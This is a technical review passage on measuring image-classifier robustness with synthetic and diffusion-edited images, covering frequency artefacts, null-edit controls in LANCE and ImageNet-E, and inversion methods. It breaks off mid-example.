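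Noise that doesn't stop people from recognising an object can still disturb a network. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, asked 14 people and 76 networks to recognise objects in low-contrast grey images with noise in one frequency band at a time. Noise impaired people only within a band about one octave wide, where the highest frequency is twice the lowest. The networks' bands were two to four times as wide and extended above and below the human one. A reviewer can therefore pass an image as clean when it has a disturbance at frequencies that a network uses.

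Krishnamachari (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies to which a model responds most depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. A tester therefore cannot use one classifier's sensitivity map for another.

### Structure and texture in synthetic training images

*When Pretty Isn't Useful*, by Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed recent study of which parts of a synthetic image cause problems for classifiers. It examines training on synthetic images, so it applies only indirectly to testing. The group took 200 ImageNet classes with 500 photographs each and used 13 openly available generators from 2022 to 2025 to produce one synthetic set of the same size per generator. They trained a fresh ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on real validation photographs.

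Classifiers trained on photographs reached 73.0% accuracy. Those trained on images generated from prompts that contained only the class name reached 45.5% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), 19.3% with Flux-dev (2024), and 9.9% with Qwen-Image (2025). The decline was not perfectly steady, but accuracy tended to be lower with newer generators, even though their images look better and follow prompts more closely.

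To find the cause, Adamkiewicz and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the information removed. They reasoned that if bad textures were responsible, removing all texture should narrow the gap between real and synthetic training, and leaving only texture should widen it. For the structure test, they trained and tested a ResNet-50 on computer-estimated depth maps, which show how far each point in a picture is from the camera and contain no colour or texture. For the texture test, they used a BagNet limited to 9 × 9 pixel patches. They also trained two classifiers on images with either the high or the low frequencies filtered out.

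Both predictions held. For all the generators, the gap was narrower with depth maps than with normal images, and wider with patches. With the frequency filters, the gap was also larger for high frequencies than for low ones. The paper plots these comparisons without listing the accuracies, and its method section swaps the definitions of the two filters, so the exact cut-offs are uncertain. Prompts taken from detailed captions of real photographs improved the results for normal images and depth maps but hardly helped the patch classifier, so a better description evidently changes what a generator draws more than how it renders surfaces.

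The paper's appendix describes a test of the autoencoder alone. The group passed the real training photographs through an encoder and decoder with no diffusion step, trained a classifier on the resulting images, and tested it on unaltered photographs.

| Training photographs | Normal images | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
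| Through SDXL's autoencoder | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Through Flux's autoencoder | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

These are the study's most useful numbers for a tester, because the scenes were identical and only the autoencoder's artefacts differed. The high-frequency classifiers lost about 14 points, so the autoencoders had damaged information that identifies objects. The classifiers trained on normal images lost only about 2 to 3 points, presumably because they could learn from the lower frequencies.

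There are two reasons not to assume that the larger gaps apply to testing. First, a training set can fail for lack of variety even when every picture in it is recognisable. The network trained on Qwen-Image's pictures scored 97.9% on new pictures from Qwen-Image but 9.9% on photographs, which suggests that the generator drew each class in a narrow and easily separated way. Second, a network trained on synthetic pictures has to learn from them what real fur looks like, whereas a network already trained on photographs needs only enough correct cues to classify a synthetic test image, and may not use the fur if the outline is clear.

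### Changing the artefact and keeping the scene

Three interventions that alter an artefact but keep the scene have published precedents, mostly in work on detectors of generated images. Each can weaken the evidence it is meant to provide.

#### Filtering out high frequencies

The simplest method is to apply the same low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, to real and synthetic images. If high-frequency artefacts lower the classifier's accuracy on synthetic images, filtering should shrink the accuracy gap between the two sets.

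A smaller gap after filtering has other possible explanations, however. Suppose a classifier scores 80% on photographs and 70% on matched synthetic images, and filtering lowers these scores to 60% and 58%, reducing the gap from 10 points to 2. The filter may have removed a misleading pattern from the synthetic images. The synthetic images may instead have lacked useful detail from the start, so the filter removed more of it from the photographs. Or the classifier may perform poorly on blurred images, so both scores are falling towards the same low level. A mild filter that left accuracy on photographs at 80% and raised accuracy on synthetic images would be much better evidence of a misleading pattern. Missing detail should not produce that result, nor should poor performance on blurred images, since no filter can restore detail and blurring would not raise accuracy.

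Adamkiewicz and colleagues avoided unfamiliar blur by training each classifier on filtered images. A tester evaluating a finished classifier cannot do this, and should first measure how much the filter alone lowers accuracy on photographs. The filter can also leave its own traces, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge about their smoothing.

The filter may also change the effect of the shift. Falling snow is largely small, sharp specks, which a strong filter erases along with the artefacts. Yin and colleagues found that putting a low-pass filter in front of a network improved its accuracy on noisy and blurred images but worsened it on foggy and low-contrast ones. A tester who filters every image before measuring the effect of fog may therefore report a larger weakness than the unfiltered classifier has. A null result applies only to the frequencies that the filter removed, and a mild filter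 leaves the missing energy at intermediate frequencies unchanged.

#### Exchanging frequencies within matched pairs

A more precise method starts from a photograph and a synthetic version of the same picture. The tester separates each image into low and high frequencies, then swaps the high frequencies, which carry the fine detail. If the classifier fails on the synthetic version and also on the photograph with synthetic fine detail, that detail is enough to cause the failure. If the classifier also gets the synthetic version right when it has real fine detail, the evidence that synthetic detail caused the original failure is stronger.

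*Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped low and high frequencies between photographs and close copies regenerated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. It moved the boundary between "low" and "high" in small steps and recorded a detector's output at each one. For images with synthetic low frequencies and real high frequencies, the output moved increasingly towards "generated" as the boundary rose to 0.25 cycles per pixel, then stayed constant. The detector tended to classify images with real low frequencies and synthetic high frequencies as real. The differences that mattered for this detector were therefore in the lower half of the frequency range, contrary to what the literature on spectral peaks would suggest. An ordinary classifier may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to try many boundaries instead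 of assuming that all artefacts are in the finest detail.

*Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019) describes an older variant that changes only the strength of the high frequencies in generated images, adjusting it to match that of photographs. This deceived a detector without visibly changing the images. The generators were GANs and other types that preceded today's diffusion models. The same adjustment would suit a test of an ordinary classifier, because it doesn't need a matching photograph for each synthetic image. However, it corrects only the average strength at each frequency and does not fix misplaced or malformed detail.

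Exchanging frequencies works only if the two pictures line up almost exactly, because the exchange moves the edges of objects along with the grain. If the synthetic dog's ear is three pixels to the left of the real one, the combined image has a blurred ear in one place and a sharp outline in another, and this doubling may cause the classifier to fail. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* relied on the close similarity of its pairs to limit this risk. Null edits are usually similar enough to their originals too, but an image generated from a prompt has no matching photograph. A useful control is to exchange frequencies between two photographs of the same scene taken a moment apart, because any loss of accuracy then comes from the exchange and not from a generator.

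#### Equalising compression and size

ImageNet's photographs are JPEGs, and differences in file format can mislead detectors of generated images. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) found that detectors trained on GenImage, a large collection of real and generated images, had partly learned to recognise JPEG compression and image size. Removing the differences in compression and size between the real and generated images made the detectors much more robust to compression and significantly changed their accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators.

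For an ordinary classifier, the corresponding step is to save the synthetic images as JPEGs of similar quality to the photographs and to shrink both sets from the same starting size with the same method. Size needs as much care as compression because shrinking a 1,024-pixel generated image to 224 pixels removes far more of its original detail than shrinking a 400-pixel photograph does, so resizing alone can make the two differ in sharpness when they reach the classifier.

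If the gap disappears after equalising, the file format may have caused it, or compression may have destroyed a generator artefact that affected the classifier. Resizing can also hide a generator's pattern. Corvi and colleagues found that blurring, sharpening, resizing and compression mostly left Stable Diffusion's pattern hardly recognisable. Recompressing everything at one quality doesn't give the images the same compression history, because the photographs have then been compressed twice and the synthetic images once.

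If a gap remains between uncompressed photographs and uncompressed synthetic images of the same classes, JPEG compression cannot be the cause. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) uses this check for detectors by reporting results separately for collections with compressed and uncompressed photographs. If the gap shrinks when a tester compresses the photographs and synthetic images equally, compression has probably removed something in the synthetic images that mattered to the classifier. If the finished product will only receive compressed images, that artefact is irrelevant to its users, and the compressed comparison is the one to report.

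### Artefacts that raise scores

Artefacts can raise a classifier's score as well as lower it. Raising it is more dangerous for a tester because a high score gives nobody a reason to look closer.

The clearest evidence comes from image search. In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied retrieval models, which rank images by how well they fit a caption. For each photograph in two captioned collections, they merged its five captions into one prompt, generated several images with Stable Diffusion XL, and kept the one most similar to the photograph according to a CLIP model. They then searched a combined collection of the photographs and their synthetic counterparts.

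| Model | Captions with the photograph ranked first | Captions with the synthetic image ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 8.9% | 61.3% |
| ViLT | 28.6% | 32.7% |
| ALIGN | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| BEiT-3 | 39.8% | 39.8% |

These figures are for Flickr30k, one of the two collections. The preference varies widely between vision-language models. It is very large in FLAVA, modest in ViLT and ALIGN, and absent at the top rank in BEiT-3. Five human raters did not share it. They found the photograph more relevant to the caption in 46% of cases and the synthetic image in 14%, and had no preference in the rest.

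Xu and colleagues attribute the bias towards generated images to invisible information that these images add to a model's internal representation. They retrained a retrieval model to stop favouring generated images and compared its representations of those images with the original model's. The changes were similar whatever the images showed. When they added the reverse of these changes to the representations of photographs, the photographs went from a disadvantage of about 10% at the top rank to an advantage of about 18%. This is evidence that generated images share a component that raises their scores, but it doesn't establish that the component comes from texture or a decoder. The generator used the same captions that later served as search queries, so its images may have shown little beyond what the captions mentioned. Many generated images could also share a tidy composition, which a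 model might score more highly than people do.

A bias in search may not carry over to classification, because a search compares many images for one caption, while a classifier compares many classes for one image. If a synthetic image's CLIP score rises by the same amount for every caption, the increase cancels when CLIP chooses between "a photo of a plate" and "a photo of a tray". The increase would hide mistakes only if it were larger for the correct caption than for the others. Xu and colleagues believe that the extra information amplifies relevance, which would have this effect, but they measured rankings, not classification. Even a uniform increase matters if a tester uses a fixed CLIP score to decide which generated images show the requested object, because more images without the object will pass than would among photographs.

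Vision-language models used as judges have a related weakness. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025), five such models scored how well generated images matched their prompts, before and after superficial manipulations such as added bounding boxes. The manipulations raised GPT-4o's average score in 68% of the combinations of subject and manipulation, and GPT-4o-mini's in 65%. The experiment did not compare generated images with photographs, and the models are now old, but it shows that a judge's scores can rise for reasons unrelated to content.

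The best hint about ordinary classifiers again comes from Adamkiewicz and colleagues. Alongside their main experiment, they ran the synthetic images through a classifier trained on photographs. Images from newer generators were generally easier for it to classify. In sample images from these generators, the object is often clearly visible in the centre of the frame, against a plain or blurred background.

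That style would especially distort a test of cluttered backgrounds. Suppose clutter lowers a classifier's accuracy by 12 points on real photographs because the classifier labels a kettle as one of the objects behind it. If the generator draws the requested clutter out of focus, accuracy might drop by only 3 points on the synthetic images. Comparing them with the base synthetic images would not correct for the blur, since the base images have little in the background to blur. A reviewer who checks that each cluttered image contains a kettle and a crowded kitchen would approve them all.

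## How much accuracy is lost when an image is regenerated without an edit?

A null edit requests no change, so it directly tests whether a classifier responds to an editing pipeline's artefacts. Published accuracy losses are mostly between 0 and about 2 points for classifiers trained on ImageNet, but one is close to 5 points for CLIP without further training on ImageNet. Most of the drops that testers attribute to a shift are larger than these losses, but some are not. The null-edit figures come from older generators and may understate the artefacts in real edits, because an editor alters much less of the picture when the request is empty.

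### Three kinds of null edit

A tester can run the whole pipeline or only part of it. Each version exposes the classifier to a different set of possible causes.

| Null edit | What the program does | What can lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder round trip | Encodes the photograph and immediately decodes it | Lost detail, decoder artefacts |
| Noising and denoising | Adds random noise up to a chosen level, then removes it | Lost detail, decoder artefacts, the denoiser's textures, redrawn content |
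| Inversion and regeneration | Works out the noise for this photograph, then denoises it with the original caption | Lost detail, decoder artefacts, the denoiser's textures, inversion errors, guidance |

The autoencoder round trip changes an image the least, and its errors are now small. The autoencoder in *SPAE* (2026) reconstructs ImageNet photographs with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.28 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 3% of the full brightness range. The compressed images also keep enough information for recognition. In *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025), CLIP models that take latents instead of pixels as input had accuracy comparable to that of ordinary CLIP models on ImageNet's validation photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found only a small loss in accuracy when they trained classifiers on reconstructed photographs. However,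 the models in both experiments could adapt to compressed images during training, so a classifier trained on ordinary photographs could lose more accuracy.

With noising and denoising, the tester chooses how much of the photograph to destroy. *MDP* (2023), a work on text-guided editing, notes that a faithful reconstruction isn't guaranteed because the noise is random. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie measured the effect on a smile classifier in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022). They noised small photographs of faces to step 60 of a 200-step schedule and denoised them without guidance, and the classifier changed its answer on 8.6% of them. Some of the new answers could be correct, since a diffusion model may well change the expression when it redraws a blurred mouth. The 8.6% therefore mixes artefacts with unintended content changes, and it comes from a small validation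 sample.

Inversion and regeneration includes the most stages and most closely matches how many editors work. Comparing it with the autoencoder round trip helps to locate a loss. If accuracy is 80% on the photographs, 79% after the autoencoder alone and 77% after inversion and regeneration, the autoencoder accounts for 1 point of the loss and the later stages for 2. Noising and denoising discards detail that inversion tries to keep and can lower accuracy more than inversion does, so it can't be treated as an intermediate step in this comparison.

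### Inversion step by step

The most common method, DDIM inversion, reverses a denoising rule called DDIM that adds no fresh randomness, so the same starting noise always produces the same image. At noise level *t*, the latent *z*ₜ is a mixture of image and noise, and *α*ₜ sets the proportion of image. The network predicts the noise, *ε*, and the program removes it to obtain a guess, *g*, at the clean latent:

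*g* = (*z*ₜ − √(1 − *α*ₜ) × *ε*) / √*α*ₜ

To denoise by one step, the program recombines the guess with slightly less of the same noise:

*z*ₜ₋₁ = √*α*ₜ₋₁ × *g* + √(1 − *α*ₜ₋₁) × *ε*

To invert by one step, it uses slightly more:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = √*α*ₜ₊₁ × *g* + √(1 − *α*ₜ₊₁) × *ε*

The two operations would cancel exactly if the network predicted the same noise at both levels. Its predictions differ a little, which causes the drift described earlier. Shorter steps bring the predictions closer together and reduce the drift, but never to zero.

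Programs usually invert at a guidance scale of 1 but edit at around 7.5, and *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that the high scale amplifies reconstruction errors until the latents leave their original path. Null-text inversion, which several of the published tests use, corrects for this. *Enhancing Text-to-Image Editing via Hybrid Mask-Informed Fusion* (2024) sets it out as an algorithm:

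1. Invert the photograph with the original caption at a guidance scale of 1 and store the latent at every step.
2. Return to the noisiest latent and start denoising at a scale of 7.5 with the same caption.
3. At each step, adjust the vector that represents the empty prompt until the denoised latent is as close as possible to the stored one.
4. Save the adjusted vector, take the step with it, and continue from the latent that the step actually reached.

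The quantity to minimise in the third stage is the squared distance

‖*z*\*ₜ₋₁ − *S*(*z*ₜ, ∅ₜ, *c*)‖²

where *z*\*ₜ₋₁ is the stored latent, *S* is one denoising step, ∅ₜ is the adjustable vector and *c* is the caption. The network's own weights stay fixed. To make an edit, the program reuses the noise and the saved vectors but changes the caption. Some error remains because the optimisation stops after a fixed number of rounds. The autoencoder's losses also remain, since the stored path begins at the encoded photograph and not at its pixels.

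*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) shows by derivation that the optimisation makes the empty prompt act like the caption. The guided prediction is *n* + *w* × (*p* − *n*), where *p* is the prediction with the caption, *n* is the prediction with the empty prompt, and *w* is the guidance scale. The stored path came from *p* alone, so at a scale of 7.5, denoising can follow it only if *n* is nearly equal to *p*. The paper therefore skips the optimisation and uses the caption's vector in place of the empty one. With either method, *p* − *n* is close to zero during a null edit, so guidance barely changes the prediction.

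### LANCE

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used null-text inversion to test ImageNet classifiers and included a null edit as a control. Its program captions a photograph, then has a language model change one aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (from a photo to a painting, for example). The word for the photograph's class stays the same. Stable Diffusion then regenerates the image from the inverted noise with the new caption. To preserve the layout, the program copies attention maps, which link words to places in the picture, from the run with the original caption. It uses CLIP to discard images whose change doesn't match the change in the caption.

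Prabhu and colleagues compared four sets of images. The photographs came from 15 classes, such as dog sled and howler monkey, for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on the surroundings. For the random edits, they used a language model to replace one word of the caption with another that was plausible in that position.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
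| Original photographs | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.42% | 56.25% |
| Reconstructions (null edits) | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.24% | 55.90% |
| Random edits | 78.81% | 81.91% | 85.79% | 50.13% |
| Targeted edits | 74.01% | 79.00% | 81.18% | 48.27% |

The null edit reduced accuracy by at most 0.35 points, while the targeted edits reduced it by between 4 and 8. Prabhu and colleagues concluded that the image generation process did not cause the loss. If the null edit is a fair control, subtracting its loss makes little difference, reducing CLIP's drop from 7.98 points to 7.63.

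The sample is small, however. The paper describes 15 classes of 50 photographs, or 750 in total, but the accuracies in the first two rows correspond to whole numbers of images out of 576. There are 781 targeted edits, so some photographs must have more than one. For ResNet-50, the drop of 5.85 points has a standard error of about 2.3 points even assuming the images are independent, so a true drop anywhere from about 1 to 10 points would fit the data. The two averages also weight the photographs differently, because a photograph with four edits counts four times among the edits and once among the originals. If the filters kept more edits of easy photographs, the measured drop would be too small.

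A classifier can have the same accuracy on originals and reconstructions but give different answers on individual images. ResNet-50 was right on 460 originals and 460 reconstructions, but the number of images with the correct class among its five highest scores rose from 552 to 554, so some of its scores must have changed. The accuracies would still match if the null edit had made 20 correct answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. The paper does not report how many answers changed in each direction.

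The null edit also can't reveal images whose labels became wrong after a targeted edit, because it leaves the labelled object in place. When 15 people judged a sample of 50 targeted edits, they found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. One failed edit turned a typewriter, labelled "space bar", into a stapler, which has no space bar. If 5% of the edits really are out-of-class images, they could account for up to 5 points of ResNet-50's drop, though the true share is probably lower because the classifier would have failed on some of those photographs anyway.

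Later users of the method haven't always kept the control. Li, Togo and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcing Pre-trained Models Using Counterfactual Images*, tested three older networks on LANCE-style edits of four classes and found that top-five accuracy fell by between 9.5 and 42.3 points, but they reported no results for unedited reconstructions. In the original experiment, ResNet-50's top-five accuracy fell by only 2.9 points across all 15 classes. The difference may come from the choice of classes, the edits or a less faithful reconstruction, and there is no way to tell without the control.

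### ImageNet-E

A larger test found a measurable loss of accuracy from the null edit. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited 4,352 ImageNet photographs from 373 classes, mostly of animals, in 11 ways each. The edits made the background simpler or busier, or resized, moved or rotated the subject. For the background edits, the program adds noise for 50 steps and then denoises, while a guidance term with strength *λ* pushes the background towards less or more complexity. The null edit runs the same procedure with *λ* set to 0.

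The table gives the accuracy loss, in points, for six of the 16 classifiers. The "busier background" edit has *λ* = 20, and the "full size" edit makes the animal as large as the frame allows. The two corrected columns subtract the null edit's loss, which leaves the drop within synthetic images.

| Classifier | Null edit | Busier background | Corrected | Full size | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
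| ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 13.35 | 11.38 | 2.71 | 0.74 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 1.87 | 8.40 | 6.53 | 1.36 | −0.51 |
| ViT-B | 0.83 | 8.43 | 7.60 | 0.62 | −0.21 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.69 | 4.86 | 4.17 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 2.17 | 11.83 | 9.66 | 9.06 | 6.89 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 4.88 | 15.28 | 10.40 | 3.33 | −1.55 |

Unlike the fine-tuned version, zero-shot CLIP chooses between class names without training on ImageNet. Li, Chen and colleagues describe the null edit's effect as negligible compared with that of the real edits. This is roughly true for busier backgrounds, which lowered accuracy by an average of 8.5 points across the 14 classifiers other than CLIP, while the null edit lowered it by 1.3.

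Even so, the correction changes how some classifiers compare. Without it, zero-shot CLIP appears more sensitive to background than ResNet-50, losing 15.28 points against 13.35. After the correction, the order reverses, with CLIP losing 10.40 points and ResNet-50 losing 11.38. EfficientNet-B3 and ViT-B lose almost the same amount before the correction, but afterwards their losses differ by about a point, or roughly 47 photographs.

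The null edit accounts for nearly three quarters of ResNet-50's loss on the full-size edit, and for four of the 16 classifiers it lowers accuracy more than the edit itself does. Subtracting it leaves those four with a negative loss, which could mean that enlarging the animal makes it easier to recognise. But the null edit is a poor match for this edit. The size edits add noise for only 25 steps instead of 50, so the subtraction probably removes too much. On the other hand, the size edits also cut out the animal, fill the hole with an inpainting program, and paste the animal back at a new scale, and the null edit does none of that. A matched control would remove the animal, fill the hole, return the animal at its original size and run 25 steps.

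The artefacts in this null edit are mostly confined to the background. At every denoising step, the program pastes a noised copy of the original animal back over the picture, so the final animal consists almost entirely of original pixels. The diffusion model also works on pixels instead of latents, so there is no autoencoder to remove detail. ResNet-50 still lost nearly 2 points of accuracy, even though the animal looked the same. It could lose more with an editor that also redraws the animal.

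### Does robust training help?

Li, Chen and colleagues also tested versions of ResNet-50 trained in ways meant to make them more robust. Adversarial training adds small changes to the training images that are designed to mislead the model. AugMix mixes several altered copies of each image. The "repainted" version was trained to favour shape, using the method Geirhos and colleagues devised.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on originals | Loss from null edit | Corrected loss from busier background |
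|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.69% | 1.97 | 11.38 |
| Adversarial | 81.96% | 0.66 | 12.96 |
| Repainted pictures | 91.57% | 2.23 | 9.96 |
| AugMix | 93.50% | 0.98 | 7.40 |
| Many standard augmentations | 94.55% | 1.05 | 6.33 |

The adversarially trained network lost the least accuracy from the null edit but had the largest corrected loss from busier backgrounds. Resistance to faint artefacts evidently doesn't make a network resistant to a change of scene. Without the correction, the standard and adversarial networks look almost equally sensitive to the background, with losses of 13.35 and 13.62 points, because artefacts account for more of the standard network's loss.

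The network trained on repainted pictures lost the most accuracy from the null edit, even though it relies less on texture than the standard network. The gap between the two is 0.26 points, or about 11 photographs, which is too small to establish that the training did harm. The result does suggest that a preference for shape offers little protection from this pipeline's artefacts. AugMix and the standard augmentations roughly halved the loss.

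### What an empty request leaves out

The argument from a null edit is that if regeneration alone does not lower accuracy, the requested change must have caused the drop on edited images. This assumes that the pipeline adds the same artefacts with or without a requested change. In *LANCE*, the reconstructions were much closer to the originals than the edits were. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images as a neural network represents them, was 13.6, against 55.4 for the targeted edits.

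That contrast shows that the edits changed far more of the picture, but it doesn't show that the edited images contain more artefacts. Replacing a snowfield with a beach raises the FID even if the beach is flawless, and small samples also inflate the score. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) also warns that standard FID often overlooks artefacts in edited images because they are so similar to the originals, and the paper compares local windows of the images instead.

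The stronger reason for doubt is that an empty request largely switches off guidance. After null-text inversion, *n* is nearly equal to the prediction for the original caption. If *p* is that prediction and *p′* is the prediction for the new caption, the guided prediction during an edit is approximately

*p* + *w* × (*p′* − *p*)

In a null edit, the new caption *p′* equals the original caption *p*, so the second term is zero at any guidance scale. In a real edit, the program multiplies the difference between the captions by about 7.5. A null edit can therefore produce almost none of the artefacts that strong guidance causes. *LANCE* also copies fewer attention maps when the requested change is large, so the program can redraw more of the rest of the scene.

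The same is true of ImageNet-E, where setting *λ* to 0 removes the guidance that produces the busier background. That guidance increases the total strength of the patterns in the image's Fourier spectrum, so it can add frequencies that a natural busy background would not have. All 16 classifiers lost accuracy when the edits made backgrounds simpler, although Li, Chen and colleagues had expected this to make objects easier to see. ResNet-50 lost 7.30 points, and the null edit accounts for 1.97 of them. The other 5.33 may come from the loss of helpful context, such as water behind a fish, or from damage caused by the guidance itself.

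### The composition measure

Research on counterfactual images, which show how a scene or a patient would have looked if one thing had been different, has a formal version of the null edit called composition. It is one of three axioms from the theory of causation that Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) turned into measures in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*. Composition requires that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves everything else unchanged (*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, 2023). Reversibility requires that a change followed by its opposite restores the original, and effectiveness requires that the requested change appears.

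*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) measures composition by applying the null edit one or more times and comparing the result with the original. It uses the average pixel difference and LPIPS, a distance based on how a trained neural network represents two images, where 0 means no difference. Repeating the edit helps reveal drift that is too small to notice after one pass. A tester could also record the classifier's accuracy after each pass, since neither distance shows whether the classifier's answer has changed.

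A good composition score is weak evidence that an editor works well. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) notes that a program that always returns its input scores perfectly on both composition and reversibility, although it is useless for editing. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) does not evaluate composition. Its method applies different guidance to the attributes that change and those that don't, and in a null edit it is unclear which attributes belong in which group.

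The conflict between exact reconstruction and useful editing also arises in practice. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, used an inversion method that recovers the photograph almost perfectly, but found many images hard to modify. They had to change the guidance so that it also pushed away from the original class. With 25 inversion steps and a guidance scale of 3, the edits changed a smile classifier's answer in 30% of cases. With 35 steps and a scale of 5, they changed it in 95%, but the faces' similarity to the originals fell from 0.90 to 0.63. Because the inversion is nearly exact, a null edit would show almost no loss at either setting, even though the real edits change the photographs by very different amounts.

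### Results from newer editors

Because of how some newer editors work, a null edit tests only their encoder and decoder. FlowEdit, for example, doesn't use inversion. At each step it adds the same noise to the source latent and the edited latent, runs the network on the first with the old description and on the second with the new one, and moves the edited latent by the difference between the two predictions. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that this procedure returns the source latent exactly if the descriptions are the same. Both runs start from the same latent, so their predictions are identical and the difference is zero at every step. This holds for any number of steps, even with a bad network. The paper presents this exactness as an advantage, which it is for preserving a patient's anatomy.

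Vishnubhatla and colleagues also compared the two approaches on 273 brain-scan images, using the same network for both. The edit enlarged the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the brain. The first row gives the distance from the original before any edit, and the third gives it after the program enlarged the ventricles and then restored them.

| Result on brain scans | With inversion | Without inversion |
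|---|---|---|
| LPIPS after reconstruction | 0.0508 | 0.0223 |
| Median LPIPS after the edit | 0.149 | 0.062 |
| LPIPS after the edit and its reversal | 0.4345 | 0.0470 |
| Share of the requested change achieved | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| Unstable results | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

With inversion, scans that were edited and then edited back ended up more than eight times as far from the original as scans that were only reconstructed. A tester who looked only at the reconstructions would have missed this. Some of the remaining distance could come from the program failing to shrink the ventricles back, which would be a content error rather than an artefact. The experiment did not measure a classifier's accuracy. Without inversion, the scans stayed much closer to the original, partly because the program made less than half of the requested change.

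The comparison is easier to interpret for photographs of faces, where both approaches used the same version of Stable Diffusion 3 to change apparent age. Their success rates were similar by one classifier's measure (0.856 with inversion and 0.866 without). But the LPIPS distance between the edited images and the originals was 0.369 with inversion and 0.078 without, so most of the distance with inversion was unnecessary for the edit.

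*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used Qwen-Image-Edit, a current editor that follows written instructions, either to remove an object or to make a null edit, in which it was instructed to preserve the content. The experiment used 500 pictures, each paired with a sentence. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged whether the sentence followed from the picture, contradicted it or did neither.

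| Share of answers that changed | Null edit | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers first | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Model reasons in writing first | 8.0% | 13.8% |

The paper concludes that reconstruction artefacts alone do not explain the effect of removing objects, and the figures support that. However, the null edit changed more than a third as many answers as the removals did when the model answered first, and more than half as many when it reasoned first. Written reasoning can magnify a tiny difference in the input, so a repeat run on the original images would help to separate the effects of artefacts from those of unstable reasoning. A changed answer is not necessarily wrong, so these percentages do not measure lost accuracy.

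### Matching the strength of the edit

A better control processes the image as heavily as the real test does but leaves the relevant content alone. The easiest improvement is to use the same settings as the real edit, including the noise level, the number of steps and the share of attention maps that the program copies. That would have solved half of the problem with ImageNet-E's size edits. Guidance would still have nothing to amplify, because the caption is unchanged. Regenerating the image with a paraphrase, such as "a dog on a lawn" for "a dog on the grass", provides a small difference for guidance to amplify.

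Reversing the edit is a more demanding control. The program adds snow to a photograph and then removes it, which leaves the original scene after two full-strength edits. If the classifier still recognises the dog, editing artefacts are unlikely to explain a failure on the snowy image. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, since two edits may do more damage than one, and some snow may remain.

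The tester can also raise the noise level of the null edit until it alters the object as much as the real edit does. For a background swap, the tester should measure change only within the object, because the background is supposed to change. Matching the amount of change doesn't guarantee the same artefacts, but it rules out the objection that the null edit barely changed the image.

### Edits that should not matter

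A second control is to edit something irrelevant to the class. Someone testing a dog classifier on images with added snow might also test it on images where a parked car in the background has been recoloured. Recolouring the car uses guidance and redraws part of the picture, as adding snow does. If recolouring the car lowers accuracy by 4 points and adding snow lowers it by 6, only 2 of the 6 points are clearly due to snow.

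The random edits in *LANCE* come close to such a control, although Prabhu and colleagues intended them as a baseline for finding difficult images. The random edits had an FID of 51.6, close to the 55.4 of the targeted edits, so they departed from the originals by a similar amount. ResNet-50 lost only 1 point on the random edits, compared with nearly 6 on the targeted edits. CLIP lost 6.1 points on the random edits and 8.0 on the targeted edits. On this evidence, artefacts are a more plausible explanation for CLIP's drop than for ResNet-50's. The reconstructions gave no reason to suspect this difference between the models.

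The evidence is thin, though. The accuracies are consistent with a set of only 387 random edits, so the 4.8-point difference between ResNet-50's scores on random and targeted edits has a standard error of about 2.6. By top-five accuracy, the random edits are instead slightly harder than the targeted ones for both ResNet-50 and CLIP. A random word can also change something that matters to the class, so artefacts alone do not explain the loss on these images.

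It is generally hard to choose an irrelevant change. Researchers test backgrounds, for example, because they don't know whether the background matters. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* uses a language model to sort the removed objects by whether they are connected with the question, and treats the resulting comparison as exploratory. Real photographs are a better guide. If a classifier is equally accurate on photographs of dogs beside red cars and beside blue cars, the car's colour is a reasonable control for that classifier.

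### Comparing image by image

Because each null edit and each real edit share a source photograph, the tester can compare them in pairs. Suppose that a tester makes both from 500 photographs, with these invented results:

| | Right in snow | Wrong in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Right on null edit | 355 | 45 |
| Wrong on null edit | 15 | 85 |

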